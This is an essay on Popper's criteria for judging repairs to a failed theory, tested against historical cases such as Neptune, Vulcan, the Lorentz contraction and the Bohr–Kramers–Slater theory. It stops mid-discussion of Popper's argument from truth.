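# Popper's requirement that a modified theory pass new and severe tests, with dark matter and dark energy as test cases

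## When a prediction fails, which assumption is to blame?

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), the philosopher Karl Popper required a theory modified after a failed prediction to pass new and severe tests. He held that the modified theory must account for the facts that defeated the old one and also predict something that nobody has yet observed. Some of its new predictions must then succeed in tests that the theory could easily have failed.

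Stars in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter allows, and most astronomers explain this by dark matter, which neither emits nor absorbs light. The expansion of the universe is also speeding up, and whatever causes this is called dark energy. Without dark matter and dark energy, the accepted theory of gravity does not fit the observations. Critics ask whether they are discoveries or just additions made to save the theory. Astronomers faced much the same question in the nineteenth century, when two planets strayed from their calculated paths.

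### The logic of a failed prediction

A theory almost never yields a prediction by itself. Newton's theory of gravity gives the force between any two bodies, but it contains no list of the bodies in the solar system. To work out where a planet will stand on a given night, an astronomer has to add the masses of the Sun and the other planets, the planet's position and speed at some earlier date, and the assumption that nothing else disturbs it. The astronomer also relies on assumptions about the telescope and the air above it. Philosophers call such additions auxiliary hypotheses. Write T for the theory, A for all the auxiliary hypotheses together and O for the predicted observation. A failed test then has this form:

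- If T and A are both true, then O occurs.
- O does not occur.
- Therefore T and A are not both true.

The argument is valid, but it establishes only that T is false, A is false, or both are. Since A consists of separate assumptions, A₁ to Aₙ, the failed prediction shows only that at least one of n + 1 statements is false.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in physics in 1906. The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine extended it in 1951 to everything people believe about the world. He wrote that statements about the external world are tested against experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", and he considered even logic and mathematics open to revision. A scientist can therefore keep T after a failed test, without self-contradiction, by blaming A.

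### Uranus and Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. Earlier astronomers had recorded it as a star as far back as 1690, so their notes gave positions for most of an orbit. No single orbit fitted both the old sightings and the new ones. By the time Neptune was discovered, Uranus was 50 to 100 arcseconds from its calculated position, according to *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016). (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree; the full Moon is about 1,800 arcseconds wide.) The error was growing by about 2 arcseconds a year.

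Krajnović lists the explanations that astronomers tried, and nearly every one gives up a different auxiliary hypothesis. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of Uranus's motion, blamed the old observations, but the planet soon left the path he had calculated from the modern ones alone. Others suggested that a comet had struck Uranus around 1781, which did not explain why the orbit went on changing. Neither a resisting medium in space nor a massive unseen moon could account for the positions recorded over more than a century. The remaining explanations were an undiscovered planet or a change to T itself, with gravity departing from Newton's law at great distances from the Sun.

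Urbain Le Verrier, the French astronomer who took up the problem in 1845, chose the planet. He first recalculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn and reworked the old observations. The misfit shrank, but it was still larger than the errors of observation. Laskar (2017) recounts in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* that Le Verrier regarded changing the law of gravity as a last resort for astronomers. People had blamed the law before, he wrote, and closer study of the facts had always proved them wrong.

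On 31 August 1846 Le Verrier published an orbit and a mass for the planet now called Neptune. He then wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory, who received the letter on 23 September and searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They found a point of light that was missing from a new star chart of the region. Le Verrier had predicted a longitude of 326°32′ as seen from the Sun, and the planet was at 327°24′. The difference was 52 arcminutes, less than two widths of the full Moon. James Challis in Cambridge had recorded the planet in August without recognising it.

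Le Verrier's orbit was badly wrong. He put the planet's average distance from the Sun at 36.15 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and allowed a range of 35.04 to 37.90, but the true figure is about 30.1. His estimate of its mass was about twice the true value. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a "happy accident", though he later accepted that Neptune does account for the motion of Uranus. Le Verrier defended himself in 1848 by arguing that distance and mass trade off against each other. A planet placed too far away but made too heavy pulls on Uranus with nearly the right strength, whereas nothing can make up for an error in direction. This seems a fair defence, because the motion of Uranus fixed the planet's direction much more tightly than its orbit, and Galle checked the direction.

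### Mercury and Vulcan

The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was much smaller. The point of the orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because the other planets pull on Mercury. Le Verrier calculated in 1859 that their pull should move it by 526.7 arcseconds per century, of which Venus contributes 280.6 and Jupiter 152.6. The observed motion was 38 arcseconds per century faster. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb revised the estimate of this excess to 42.95 arcseconds in 1882, and *Empirical Foundations of the Relativistic Gravity* (Ni, 2005) gives a later value of 42.98 ± 0.04.

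Le Verrier's data were very good, so the excess was unlikely to be measurement error, even though it was less than half an arcsecond a year. Observers had timed Mercury's transits across the face of the Sun since 1697. Once he added the 38 arcseconds a century, his theory matched all of them to within a second, and most to within half a second.

He tried the known planets first. Making Venus about a tenth heavier would have removed the excess, but the mass of Venus also affects how fast the tilt of the Earth's axis changes, and a heavier Venus gave the wrong rate. So he proposed an unseen cause, as he had for Uranus. It could be a planet inside Mercury's orbit or, since nobody had noticed such a planet crossing the Sun, a swarm of smaller bodies.

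The data only loosely constrained this planet's mass and orbit, as they had Neptune's. Batygin, Adams and colleagues (2019) show in *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* that the extra motion of Mercury's perihelion depends on the unseen planet's mass multiplied by the square of its distance from the Sun. A planet of about three Earth masses circling the Sun every three days would produce the observed 43 arcseconds per century, and so would a lighter one farther out.

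In December 1859 a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a small dark body cross the Sun on 26 March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, inspected his instruments and was satisfied. On 2 January 1860 Le Verrier reported the sighting to the Academy of Sciences, and the planet became known as Vulcan. He calculated an orbit from Lescarbault's figures and announced dates for further transits. When no planet appeared, he adjusted the orbit. Two experienced American observers reported objects near the Sun during the eclipse of 1878, but their positions did not agree. Astronomers at the Lick Observatory photographed the region around the Sun at three more eclipses and in 1908 declared the matter closed. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

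### The same move, twice

Here are the two cases side by side.

| | Uranus | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Failed prediction | Position wrong by 50–100″ in the 1840s | Perihelion moving 38″ per century too fast (1859), later revised to 43″ |
| Theory kept | Newton's law of gravity | Newton's law of gravity |
| Assumption given up | No undiscovered body disturbs Uranus | No undiscovered body disturbs Mercury |
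| Replacement | A planet beyond Uranus | A planet, or a swarm, inside Mercury's orbit |
| Result | Galle found Neptune on 23 September 1846 | No confirmed sighting |

In both cases T, together with the auxiliary hypotheses, implied an orbit that observation contradicted. Both times Le Verrier kept T and replaced the hypothesis that nothing else was there with the hypothesis that something of a particular mass was there, chosen to make the calculation match the observations. Both repairs were logically acceptable and used much the same mathematics, so anyone who examined only the reasoning in 1859 would have had no grounds for calling one good science and the other bad.

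Deciding in advance where to put the blame doesn't help either. Le Verrier's policy was to suspect the auxiliary hypotheses first, which led him to Neptune but also to Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. If he had suspected Newton's theory first, he would have been right about Mercury but wrong about Uranus.

A third possibility is that a number used in the calculation is wrong, as in a later episode that Batygin and colleagues also recount. Small discrepancies seemed to remain in the orbit of Uranus after the discovery of Neptune, and the American astronomer Percival Lowell inferred another planet of about seven Earth masses. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, working at the observatory Lowell had founded, found Pluto close to the expected place. Pluto turned out to be some 3,200 times too light to have caused the discrepancies. They disappeared once astronomers used data from the Voyager 2 spacecraft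 to revise Neptune's mass by half a per cent, with no change to Newton's law or the list of large planets.

Even repeated failures do not force anyone to give up an auxiliary hypothesis, because another one can protect it. *And if Vulcan was a primordial black hole of planetary-mass ?* (2025) revives Vulcan as a small black hole left over from the early universe, which would explain why nobody has seen it. The paper's own calculations count against the idea, because with Le Verrier's orbit for Vulcan, the perihelion motions of Venus, the Earth and Mars differ by at least a factor of two from those of general relativity. It still concludes that Vulcan is not definitively ruled out, which is correct as a matter of pure logic.

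### Popper's reply to Duhem and Quine

In his reply to Duhem and Quine in chapter 10 of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper conceded that scientists can often test only a large part of a theoretical system, and sometimes only the whole of it. In such cases, he wrote, it is "sheer guesswork" which part is at fault. He thought this a serious problem only for people who expect science to prove its theories. Someone who already regards every theory as a guess can easily accept that the diagnosis of an error is a guess too.

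People who discuss a problem take a great deal for granted, and Popper called this their background knowledge. For Le Verrier it included the theory of the telescope and the masses of Jupiter and Saturn. Popper did not consider background knowledge certain, or even probable. Anyone may challenge any piece of it at any time, but nobody can challenge all of it at once, so criticism has to proceed piece by piece.

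Popper also thought that Quine's argument goes too far, because we can sometimes find out which assumption the failed prediction needed. He took his model from logic. If a set of objects satisfies two of a system's three axioms but violates the third, then the third does not follow from the other two. Similarly, if an observed counterexample satisfies every assumption except one, that assumption is at fault. His example was the law of parity, according to which the mirror image of any physical process is also a possible process. Physicists gave it up in 1957 and kept most of the surrounding theory.

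To use this method, one must already know that the counterexample satisfies the other assumptions. Nobody in 1845 could check whether the region beyond Uranus was empty, so Le Verrier could not have used the method to decide whether the list of planets or the law of gravity was wrong. The method works better when an assumption enters more than one calculation. For example, changing the mass of Venus to fix Mercury's orbit made the calculation of the Earth's tilt wrong, so Le Verrier could rule out that change without settling anything else. Popper's reply shows that scientists can sometimes narrow down which assumption is at fault, but it does not give them a procedure that always works.

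Bamford's doctoral thesis, *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* (1989), which uses Neptune as its main case, gives a more hostile reading. Popper held that the motion of Uranus had, on the face of it, refuted Newton's law. Bamford replies that astronomers in general never thought so, and were right. They knew so little about the region beyond Uranus that "there is no other planet" was merely a convenient assumption, while Newton's law had a great deal of evidence behind it, so it was rational to doubt the assumption first. This explains well why Le Verrier looked for a planet in 1846. It is less helpful about Mercury, where much the same reasoning made Vulcan a sensible guess in 1859 and the guess was wrong. Popper's rule concerns whether a repair is an advance, and scientists can have good reason to try a repair that turns out not to be one.

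To state that rule, he needed a way to compare a theory's content before and after a repair. He called any possible observation report that a theory rules out a potential falsifier. A theory's empirical content is the class of all its potential falsifiers, so a theory that rules out more has more content. Newton's law combined with "some body somewhere disturbs Uranus" rules out almost nothing that an astronomer could report. Le Verrier was already more specific in June 1846, when he put the planet at a longitude of about 325° on 1 January 1847, give or take 10°. A thorough search of that strip of sky that found no planet would have contradicted him. The Vulcan hypothesis also had potential falsifiers as long as Le Verrier gave dates for the planet's transits, because an empty solar disc on the right day counted against it. His alternative, a swarm of bodies too small to see individually,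 had far fewer, because it led observers to expect an empty disc.

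## The 1934 rule that an added hypothesis must make a theory easier to refute

Popper gave a rule for judging repairs to a theory long before *Conjectures and Refutations*, in *Logik der Forschung*, published in Vienna in the autumn of 1934. The English edition, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), keeps the original text and puts his second thoughts in starred footnotes. In one of them he withdraws part of his example.

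### Four ways to rescue a theory

Popper proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. He expected objections from conventionalists such as the German philosopher Hugo Dingler, who held that people invent the laws of nature and then use them to decide what counts as a measurement. On this view, a clock whose readings conflict with the laws of mechanics is inaccurate, so no clock can refute those laws.

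Popper thought conventionalism was consistent, but he rejected it because he wanted something different from science. While a science develops slowly, he and the conventionalist have little to disagree about. When new experiments threaten an established system, the conventionalist tries to save it, whereas Popper welcomes the failed prediction because it may lead to new discoveries.

He listed four main ways of saving a system, which he called conventionalist stratagems, and proposed a rule to meet each.

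- Someone can introduce an ad hoc hypothesis, which here means one adopted only to remove the conflict. Popper accepts an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the system more testable.
- Someone can change a definition, for example by deciding that a black bird cannot be a swan. Popper allows useful changes, but he treats the result as a modified system that scientists must examine again as if it were new. He forbids anyone to change the use of a word surreptitiously.
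- Someone can doubt the experimenter, who may have been careless or may have lied. Popper thinks this is sometimes right, as with reports of occult phenomena. But if other people can test the experiment, they must either accept the result or produce counter-experiments.
- Someone can doubt the theoretician, and say that a better one would have derived the right answer from the old theory. Dingler, for instance, believed that physicists would one day derive the theory of electricity from Newton's theory of gravitation. Popper ignores appeals to derivations that nobody has yet found.

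Popper did not claim the list was complete. He thought physicists hardly needed the warning, but he told sociologists and psychologists to watch for new stratagems and accused psychoanalysts of often using them.

### The same words, refutable or not

Popper conceded to the conventionalists that nobody can tell from the logical form of a set of statements whether it is a refutable theory or a set of disguised definitions. For example, two physicists can both write down the law that a body moves in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it, yet treat it differently. One takes every curved path as proof that a force is acting, so for that physicist the law can never fail. The other says in advance which forces exist and how to detect them, and will give up the law, or the list of forces, if a body swerves when none of them is acting.

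Popper concluded that we can call a theory empirical or conventional only with reference to the methods people apply to it. Falsifiability therefore has two parts. Logically, the theory must have potential falsifiers. Scientists must also decide not to rescue the theory by a stratagem when one turns up. Popper admitted that this second part can hardly be made precise.

### What the rule requires

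Popper's rule is that an auxiliary hypothesis must make the system easier to refute. He added that we should regard introducing such a hypothesis as an attempt to construct a new system, and then ask whether that system, if adopted, would be a real advance in knowledge. The rule therefore applies to the theory and all its auxiliary hypotheses together, and a hypothesis that looks arbitrary by itself may still pass.

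To apply the rule, we need to compare how falsifiable theories are. Popper's simplest solution was to call theory X more falsifiable than theory Y if X rules out everything Y does and something more. Counting potential falsifiers does not work, because every falsifiable theory has infinitely many. If a theory rules out an event, it also rules out that event combined with any other.

Suppose astronomers hold that all planets move in ellipses, and suppose only four reports are possible. They could add either Kepler's area law, which states that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, or an exception for Mercury.

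| Possible report | All planets move in ellipses | The same, with the area law | The same, except for Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars leaves its ellipse | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Mercury leaves its ellipse | Ruled out | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Mars keeps to its ellipse at constant speed | Allowed | Ruled out | Allowed |
| Mars keeps to its ellipse and obeys the area law | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

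The original theory rules out two of the reports. Adding the area law rules out a third as well, so Popper accepts the addition. With the exception for Mercury, the theory rules out only one of the original two, so he rejects the exception, even if Mercury has left its ellipse and the exception makes the theory fit. Merely adding a premise never reduces a theory's content, because everything that followed before still follows. Content falls when the new hypothesis removes a claim that was part of the theory.

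Worrall's *Adhocness and Content-Increase* (2003) gives a real case that comes close to the exception for Mercury. Immanuel Velikovsky claimed that Jupiter threw out a comet that passed close to the Earth, caused disasters described in the Bible, and later became the planet Venus. Other peoples who kept records at the time should have noted such events, but several had not. Velikovsky replied that these peoples had suffered from collective amnesia. With this reply, a literate culture without records of a disaster, which had been evidence against his theory, fitted it as well as a culture that had such records.

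Popper's rule exempts statements that are used to defend a theory but concern a single event and do not really belong to the theoretical system. He called them "quite harmless". His example is the assumption that a measurement nobody can repeat was due to error. In his view, a few stray reports do not refute a theory, and scientists should count it as refuted only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it. Bouvard's distrust of the old sightings of Uranus was fairly harmless in this sense until the planet also strayed from his tables, a discrepancy any observatory could check.

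The biologist and logician J. H. Woodger asked Popper how often an effect has to recur before it counts as reproducible. Popper answered that in some cases it need not recur at all, as long as others can test the report. For example, if someone reports a family of white ravens at the New York zoo and the birds then die, other people can still question witnesses and look at documents.

### Pauli's principle and the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction

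Popper's example of a good auxiliary hypothesis was the exclusion principle, which the physicist Wolfgang Pauli announced in January 1925. It states that no two identical particles of a class that includes electrons can be in the same quantum state. According to *January 1925*, a short history from the American Physical Society, it gave the periodic table its first theoretical basis. Without the principle, all the electrons in a heavy atom could settle into the state of lowest energy. Because of it, they must fill higher states one after another, and elements whose outer electrons are arranged alike behave alike. Since the principle is a prohibition, adding it to a theory of the atom makes the theory rule out more.

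Popper's example of a bad added hypothesis was the contraction hypothesis of George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through a medium, the ether, and that the Earth moves through it too. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect this motion. They split a beam of light, sent the halves to mirrors and back along two arms at right angles to each other, and recombined them to produce bright and dark fringes. Turning the apparatus should have shifted the fringes, but they found no shift of the expected size.

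The expected shift follows from a short calculation. Let L be the length of each arm, c the speed of light, v the speed of the apparatus through the ether, and s = √(1 − v²/c²), which is slightly less than 1. Light then takes these times to go out and back:

- Along the direction of motion: 2L/(cs²)
- Across it: 2L/(cs)

Light takes longer to travel out and back along the arm pointing in the direction of motion than along the other arm. FitzGerald in 1889 and Lorentz in 1892 independently suggested that motion through the ether changes the dimensions of bodies. If the arm pointing in the direction of motion shrinks from L to sL, its time becomes 2L/(cs), the same as for the other arm. At the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres a second, the required contraction is only five parts in a billion. A ruler laid along the arm would shrink too, so nobody could measure the contraction directly.

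In 1934 Popper wrote that the Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored agreement between theory and experiment. He credited the advance to Einstein's theory of relativity, which predicted new effects and so could be tested in new ways.

### Why the contraction was testable after all

*Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction* (Giovanelli, 2017) recounts how the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum corrected Popper in 1959 by pointing to an experiment that Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had published in 1932. They used arms of unequal length, L₁ and L₂. If the contraction is the only effect of motion, the two halves of the beam return at times that differ by 2(L₁ − L₂)/(cs). With equal arms this difference is zero at any speed. With unequal arms it depends on s, and therefore on v, which changes as the Earth turns and goes round the Sun. The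 fringes should then drift over days and months, but Kennedy and Thorndike found no drift.

So the contraction hypothesis did have a falsifiable consequence, which turned out to be false. A defender of the ether can add that moving clocks run slow by the same factor s. The vibrations of the light source act as a clock, so the measured difference becomes 2(L₁ − L₂)/c, which does not depend on speed. Grünbaum showed that the ether theory with both amendments accounts for all the optical experiments that support special relativity.

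Popper accepted the correction. In a footnote to the English edition he called his statement "a mistake", but added that the hypothesis was still less testable than special relativity and might illustrate "degrees of adhocness". Bamford objects that there are no such degrees, because a hypothesis either can be tested independently of the fact it explains or cannot. His objection to the phrase is fair, but testability does come in degrees, so the comparison with relativity still makes sense. Einstein required all physical laws to take the same form for all observers in uniform motion, including laws that nobody had discovered yet. The contraction and the slowing of clocks concern only rods and clocks, and physicists added each to the ether theory to account for a particular result.

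Ronald Laymon disputed Grünbaum's argument in *Independent Testability* (1980). He argued that practical difficulties keep the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment from testing the ether theory without contraction, and that if we ignore those difficulties, the experiment becomes a version of Michelson and Morley's. This weakens the claim that the contraction hypothesis became open to a new kind of test. It doesn't restore Popper's original statement, because the hypothesis alone still predicts a drift when the interferometer's arms are unequal.

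In another defence of Lorentz, the London philosopher of science Elie Zahar argued in 1973 that the contraction was not ad hoc even by stricter standards than Popper's, one of which used Zahar's own definition of a new fact. Lorentz had derived the contraction from a more general assumption, that motion through the ether affects the forces between molecules in the same way as electric forces. From this and the accepted theory of electromagnetism he could calculate the change in a body's shape, so he did not have to choose the amount to fit Michelson's result. But MathPages, a website on mathematics and physics, notes that Lorentz admitted having no real justification for the assumption except that it explained the result. Zahar's defence therefore seems stronger on the size of the contraction than on the reason for expecting one.

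Other standard examples of ad hoc hypotheses have turned out to be testable. Ancient astronomers explained why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards by supposing that it travels on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moves round the Earth. Worrall points out that this also places Mars nearest the Earth, and so brightest, in the middle of its backward motion, which is what observers see. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, Lodovico delle Colombe replied that a smooth transparent crystal covered them, so that the Moon was still a perfect sphere. The idea was far-fetched, but Bamford notes that a visitor to the Moon could have tested it.

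### Can the rule condemn a true theory?

Maher (2010), in *Popper on Auxiliary Hypotheses*, objects that Popper's rule can make scientists blame a true theory for a failed test. This happens when an auxiliary hypothesis is false and nobody can think of a more testable replacement for it. His example is beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron. By the 1920s physicists had found that the products carried away less energy than the decay should release, and some leading physicists thought that energy was not conserved. Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle, later named the neutrino, carried off the rest. Nobody could detect it at the time, so on Maher's reading Popper's rule forbade the suggestion. Physicists detected the neutrino in 1956, and energy is conserved.

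Popper discussed this case in 1974, in a passage that Bamford quotes. He agreed that Pauli had introduced the neutrino as an ad hoc hypothesis with no hope of independent evidence, and he took this as a warning "not to pronounce too severe an edict against ad hoc hypotheses". Bamford thinks Popper conceded too much because he had shifted from one meaning of "testable" to another. A hypothesis is testable in the logical sense if some possible observation would contradict it, and in the practical sense if somebody can make that observation now. The 1934 rule uses the logical sense. The neutrino hypothesis had potential falsifiers from the start, since a particle that carries away energy must also carry away momentum, which should be detectable in the recoil of the nucleus.

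This answers Maher's example but not his general point. A theory may well be true even though every repair anyone can think of is vague, and the rule then counts against the theory. Popper would not have been troubled, because he held that no disproof is conclusive and that scientists may reopen any verdict. Failing the rule is a reason to withhold credit from a repair but a poor reason to stop working on it. J. Christopher Hunt argues in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2012) that the term "ad hoc" is meaningless because later data sometimes remove the label. That follows if the label records only what people can test at present, but Popper compares potential falsifiers, and that comparison does not change when someone builds a better detector.

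### When saying less is an improvement

Bamford also denies that a loss of content is always a fault. In 1679 Robert Hooke published the law that a springy body stretches in proportion to the force on it. Early in the nineteenth century engineers found that a material loaded beyond a certain stress, its elastic limit, does not spring back. They also found that moving parts such as railway axles can break under loads they have carried safely for years, a process known as fatigue. Each discovery narrowed the range of cases to which scientists applied Hooke's law, and Bamford counts each as progress.

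Bamford applies the same reasoning to an example from the philosopher Alan Chalmers. The theory that bread nourishes failed when many people in a French village died after eating bread made in the ordinary way. Chalmers considers the repair "all bread nourishes, except that batch" and rejects it because it rules out less than the original. Bamford agrees that the repair is bad, but his reason is that the deaths were caused by ergot, a fungus in the grain, and had nothing to do with the village. Anyone who believed the repaired theory would expect infected bread from the next village to be safe.

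A defender of Popper can answer that his rule applies to the whole system. Engineers who measure the elastic limit of steel no longer apply Hooke's law beyond it, but they can now predict where permanent bending begins and how many cycles of stress an axle will survive. The hypothesis "ergot poisons bread" rules out wholesome bread from heavily infected grain anywhere in the world. In both cases the finished system rules out more than the old one did. But the first person to find that a wire stays stretched after a heavy load could say only that Hooke's law holds for lighter ones, and was right to say it. Popper's rule explains why the later theory was an advance, but it is a poor guide to what that person should have believed in the meantime.

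### Comparing theories that contradict each other

Grünbaum published a more technical objection in three articles in 1976, which Worrall explains. Popper's comparison works only if one class of potential falsifiers contains the other, and a repair normally contradicts the assumption it replaces. The case of Neptune shows what goes wrong. Suppose that astronomers can report only whether Uranus is on its old path or has strayed by the amount that Le Verrier calculated, and whether or not a planet of the right mass is in his strip of sky. There are four combined reports:

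- The old system, with no unknown planet, allows only "on the path, no planet" and rules out the other three.
- Le Verrier's system allows only "off the path, planet present" and rules out the other three.

Each system rules out the one report that the other allows, so neither system's class of ruled-out reports contains the other's. By Popper's definition, the two systems are not comparable in falsifiability, so the best-known successful repair in astronomy does not satisfy his rule.

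Popper's other measures of content don't help here. One sets the content of a theory equal to 1 minus its probability. But he also held that every universal theory has probability zero, so all such theories have the same content, 1. Another measure compares the questions that two theories can answer. In the example, both systems answer the question whether there is a planet in the strip, one with no and the other with yes, so they have equal content on this measure.

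Worrall accepts Grünbaum's criticism and tries to save the idea behind the rule. For large changes of theory, he replaces the old theory with a near copy. Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate contradicts Newton's theory, in which the acceleration grows as the body approaches the Earth's centre. Over the height of the Tower of Pisa, about 56 metres, the difference is roughly two parts in 100,000. Newton's theory therefore implies a law that Galileo could not have distinguished from his own, and it also covers the planets. No near copy of Newton's theory follows from Galileo's law, so Newton's theory says more in a clear sense.

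Worrall gives up comparing total content when an auxiliary hypothesis changes. He asks how much additional evidence supports the system after the change, excluding the data used to build the new hypothesis. On this account, Galle's sighting of Neptune supports the repaired system, but the motion of Uranus does not, because Le Verrier used it to calculate Neptune's position. Vulcan's predicted transits were just as testable as Neptune's position, but those predictions failed, and a rule that requires only testability does not distinguish the two cases. In 1963 Popper added the requirement that some of the new predictions succeed.

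## The 1963 requirement that the new theory pass new and severe tests

Popper added this requirement in chapter 10 of *Conjectures and Refutations*. He considered a scientist whose theory has failed and who wants a replacement. The new theory should explain whatever the old one explained, the facts it could not explain and the results that refuted it. If possible, it should also clear up theoretical difficulties, for instance by making an ad hoc hypothesis unnecessary. People had asked Popper what more he could want from a theory that managed all this, and he answered with three requirements:

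- The theory should start from a simple, new and powerful idea that unifies things nobody had connected before, as gravitational attraction connects planets and apples.
- It must be independently testable. Apart from the facts it was designed to explain, it must have new testable consequences, preferably of a new kind.
- It should pass some new and severe tests.

Popper admitted that the demand for a unifying idea is rather vague, but he thought one important part of it was testability, which he could define. He required independent testability because people can construct a theory to fit any set of facts. An independently testable theory is a potential advance however its tests turn out, since it leads people to experiments they would not otherwise have thought of.

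Popper called the requirements of unity and testability formal because they can be judged largely by analysing the old and new theories. Only experiment can settle whether a theory meets his third requirement, success, so he called it material.

### A theory that failed its first test

Popper thought that a theory could have value even without any successes. He wrote that some of the most admirable theories ever conceived had failed their first test. His example was the theory of radiation that Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater published in 1924.

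Arthur Compton had recently found that X-rays gain wavelength when electrons scatter them. Einstein's hypothesis of light quanta explains this well, because an X-ray then behaves like a particle that gives up some of its energy to the electron it hits. Bohr rejected light quanta because he could not reconcile them with interference, in which light behaves like a wave. He and his co-authors kept the wave picture of light and proposed that energy and momentum balance only on average over very many events, and not in each collision. *Concerning Energy* (2019) quotes their paper as reducing the conservation of energy to "a statistical law". No existing evidence contradicted their proposal, since Compton had measured the scattered X-rays but not the electrons that recoiled from them.

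Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger, working together in Berlin, saw that they could test the theory on individual events. *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi* (Bonolis, 2011) describes their apparatus. Two adjacent counters stood in hydrogen, separated by a thin aluminium window. Bothe and Geiger sent a narrow beam of X-rays through the first counter, which registered recoiling electrons. If a scattered quantum passed through the window, it could knock an electron out of a platinum foil, and the second counter registered that electron. Photographic film recorded the two signals side by side, so Bothe and Geiger could time them to a tenth of a millisecond.

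If light consists of quanta, every scattered quantum comes with a recoiling electron, so the counters should respond together at a rate the experimenters could estimate from the geometry of the apparatus. According to Bohr, Kramers and Slater, the electron recoils only occasionally and independently of the scattered radiation, so the counters should respond together only by chance. Bothe and Geiger estimated a 1 in 400,000 probability that chance would produce as many coincidences as they had seen. Compton and Alfred Simon soon confirmed with a cloud chamber that collisions between X-rays and electrons conserve energy and momentum.

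Bothe then tried the reverse arrangement. He put a metal foil between two counters that faced each other and made the foil give off X-rays. A single quantum can travel in only one direction, so the light-quantum theory predicted no coincidences, but the 1924 theory predicted some. He found no systematic coincidences at the rate the 1924 theory predicted.

Popper thought Bohr, Kramers and Slater deserved some of the credit for the experiment that refuted their theory, because they had indirectly suggested it. *Concerning Energy* calls the theory a "confusing detour", replaced within two years by one that strictly conserved energy. But *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (2023) points out that part of it survived, because Kramers used its representation of an atom as a set of imaginary oscillators in a theory of how atoms scatter light. According to *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota*, Slater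 returned in July 1925 to an idea that Bohr and Kramers had talked him out of, in which a field guides real light quanta. Popper therefore had good reason to say that a theory can fail the third requirement and still make an important contribution.

### Why refutations are not enough

Popper nevertheless thought the requirement indispensable to science as a whole. He remarked that Bohr, Kramers and Slater had rightly aimed at more than an important contribution. A single theory may fail, but he believed that science would stop progressing unless scientists reasonably often made new predictions that succeeded. His examples were the bending of starlight by the Sun and Paul Dirac's prediction of antiparticles.

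One of his arguments returns to the problem of which assumption to blame for a failed prediction. It can be set out as follows:

1. A failed prediction contradicts a whole system of assumptions, so scientists have to guess which part is at fault.
2. They can make a reasonable guess only if they have some ground for suspecting one part more than another.
3. Successful predictions provide that ground.
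4. Therefore, if every theory failed as soon as anyone tested it, scientists would not know which part to change.

The 1924 theory fits this argument quite well. Physicists knew that the part to give up was its merely statistical conservation of energy, because the same experiment was a success for the light-quantum theory, which assumes strict conservation. Le Verrier also relied on a success when he decided against assuming a heavier Venus, because the accepted mass already gave the right result for the Earth's tilt.

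The weak point is the third premise, because a success can also mislead. The discovery of Neptune in 1846 using Newton's law gave astronomers one more reason to attribute the anomaly in Mercury's orbit to an unseen planet, and they were wrong. Popper could reply that he claimed to offer only clues. But he also held that corroboration, his word for how well a theory has stood up to severe tests, is a report on its past performance and does not make it probably true. If so, it is hard to see why past success should direct suspicion away from a theory, as Popper's argument requires.

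### Attaching an arbitrary prediction

Popper's other argument is that independent testability alone does not keep out ad hoc theories. Suppose someone in 1860 had proposed that Newton's law holds for every planet except Mercury. The exception only removes the failure. Now suppose the same person adds that a bright comet will appear in the constellation Lyra on 1 May 1861. The combined theory accounts for Mercury and has a new consequence that anyone can check, so it is independently testable. Attaching an untested prediction makes any ad hoc theory independently testable in the same way, and Popper suggested that a science fiction writer could supply the prediction. He concluded that we have to require the new predictions to succeed to keep such theories out.

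Tachibana, in *Falsificationism versus Corroborationism*, objects that this argument depends on recognising a fantastic prediction before anyone has tested it, since people who already know that the prediction is fantastic are not really testing anything, and people who do not know have no right to call it fantastic. But the trouble with the comet is that it has no connection with Mercury, not that it is unlikely. Anyone can see in advance that if no comet appeared, the theory's defender would drop the comet and keep the exception, and that if one did appear, the exception would be no more credible than before.

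This reply also exposes a gap in Popper's argument, because an attached prediction can succeed. The defender might be lucky or, more realistically, might borrow the prediction from a better theory. In early September 1846 anyone could have taken Le Verrier's published position for the unknown planet and attached it to an ad hoc theory of the tides. Galle's discovery would then have given the combination a new and striking success. The combined theory would meet the demand for success, and only the demand for a unifying idea would exclude it. Popper wanted a theory to meet all three requirements, so his position survives the example, but it then depends on the demand for a unifying idea, which he himself found the hardest of the three to state clearly.

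### The argument from truth

Popper expected someone to object that all this was only good psychological advice for scientists, so he gave three further reasons that he regarded as logical or methodological.

Popper took the first from the idea of truth. Whatever follows from a true theory is true, so if a true theory is independently testable, its new predictions will succeed. Success is therefore a necessary condition for the truth of such a theory. He added that it is not a sufficient one, since a false theory can also make successful predictions.

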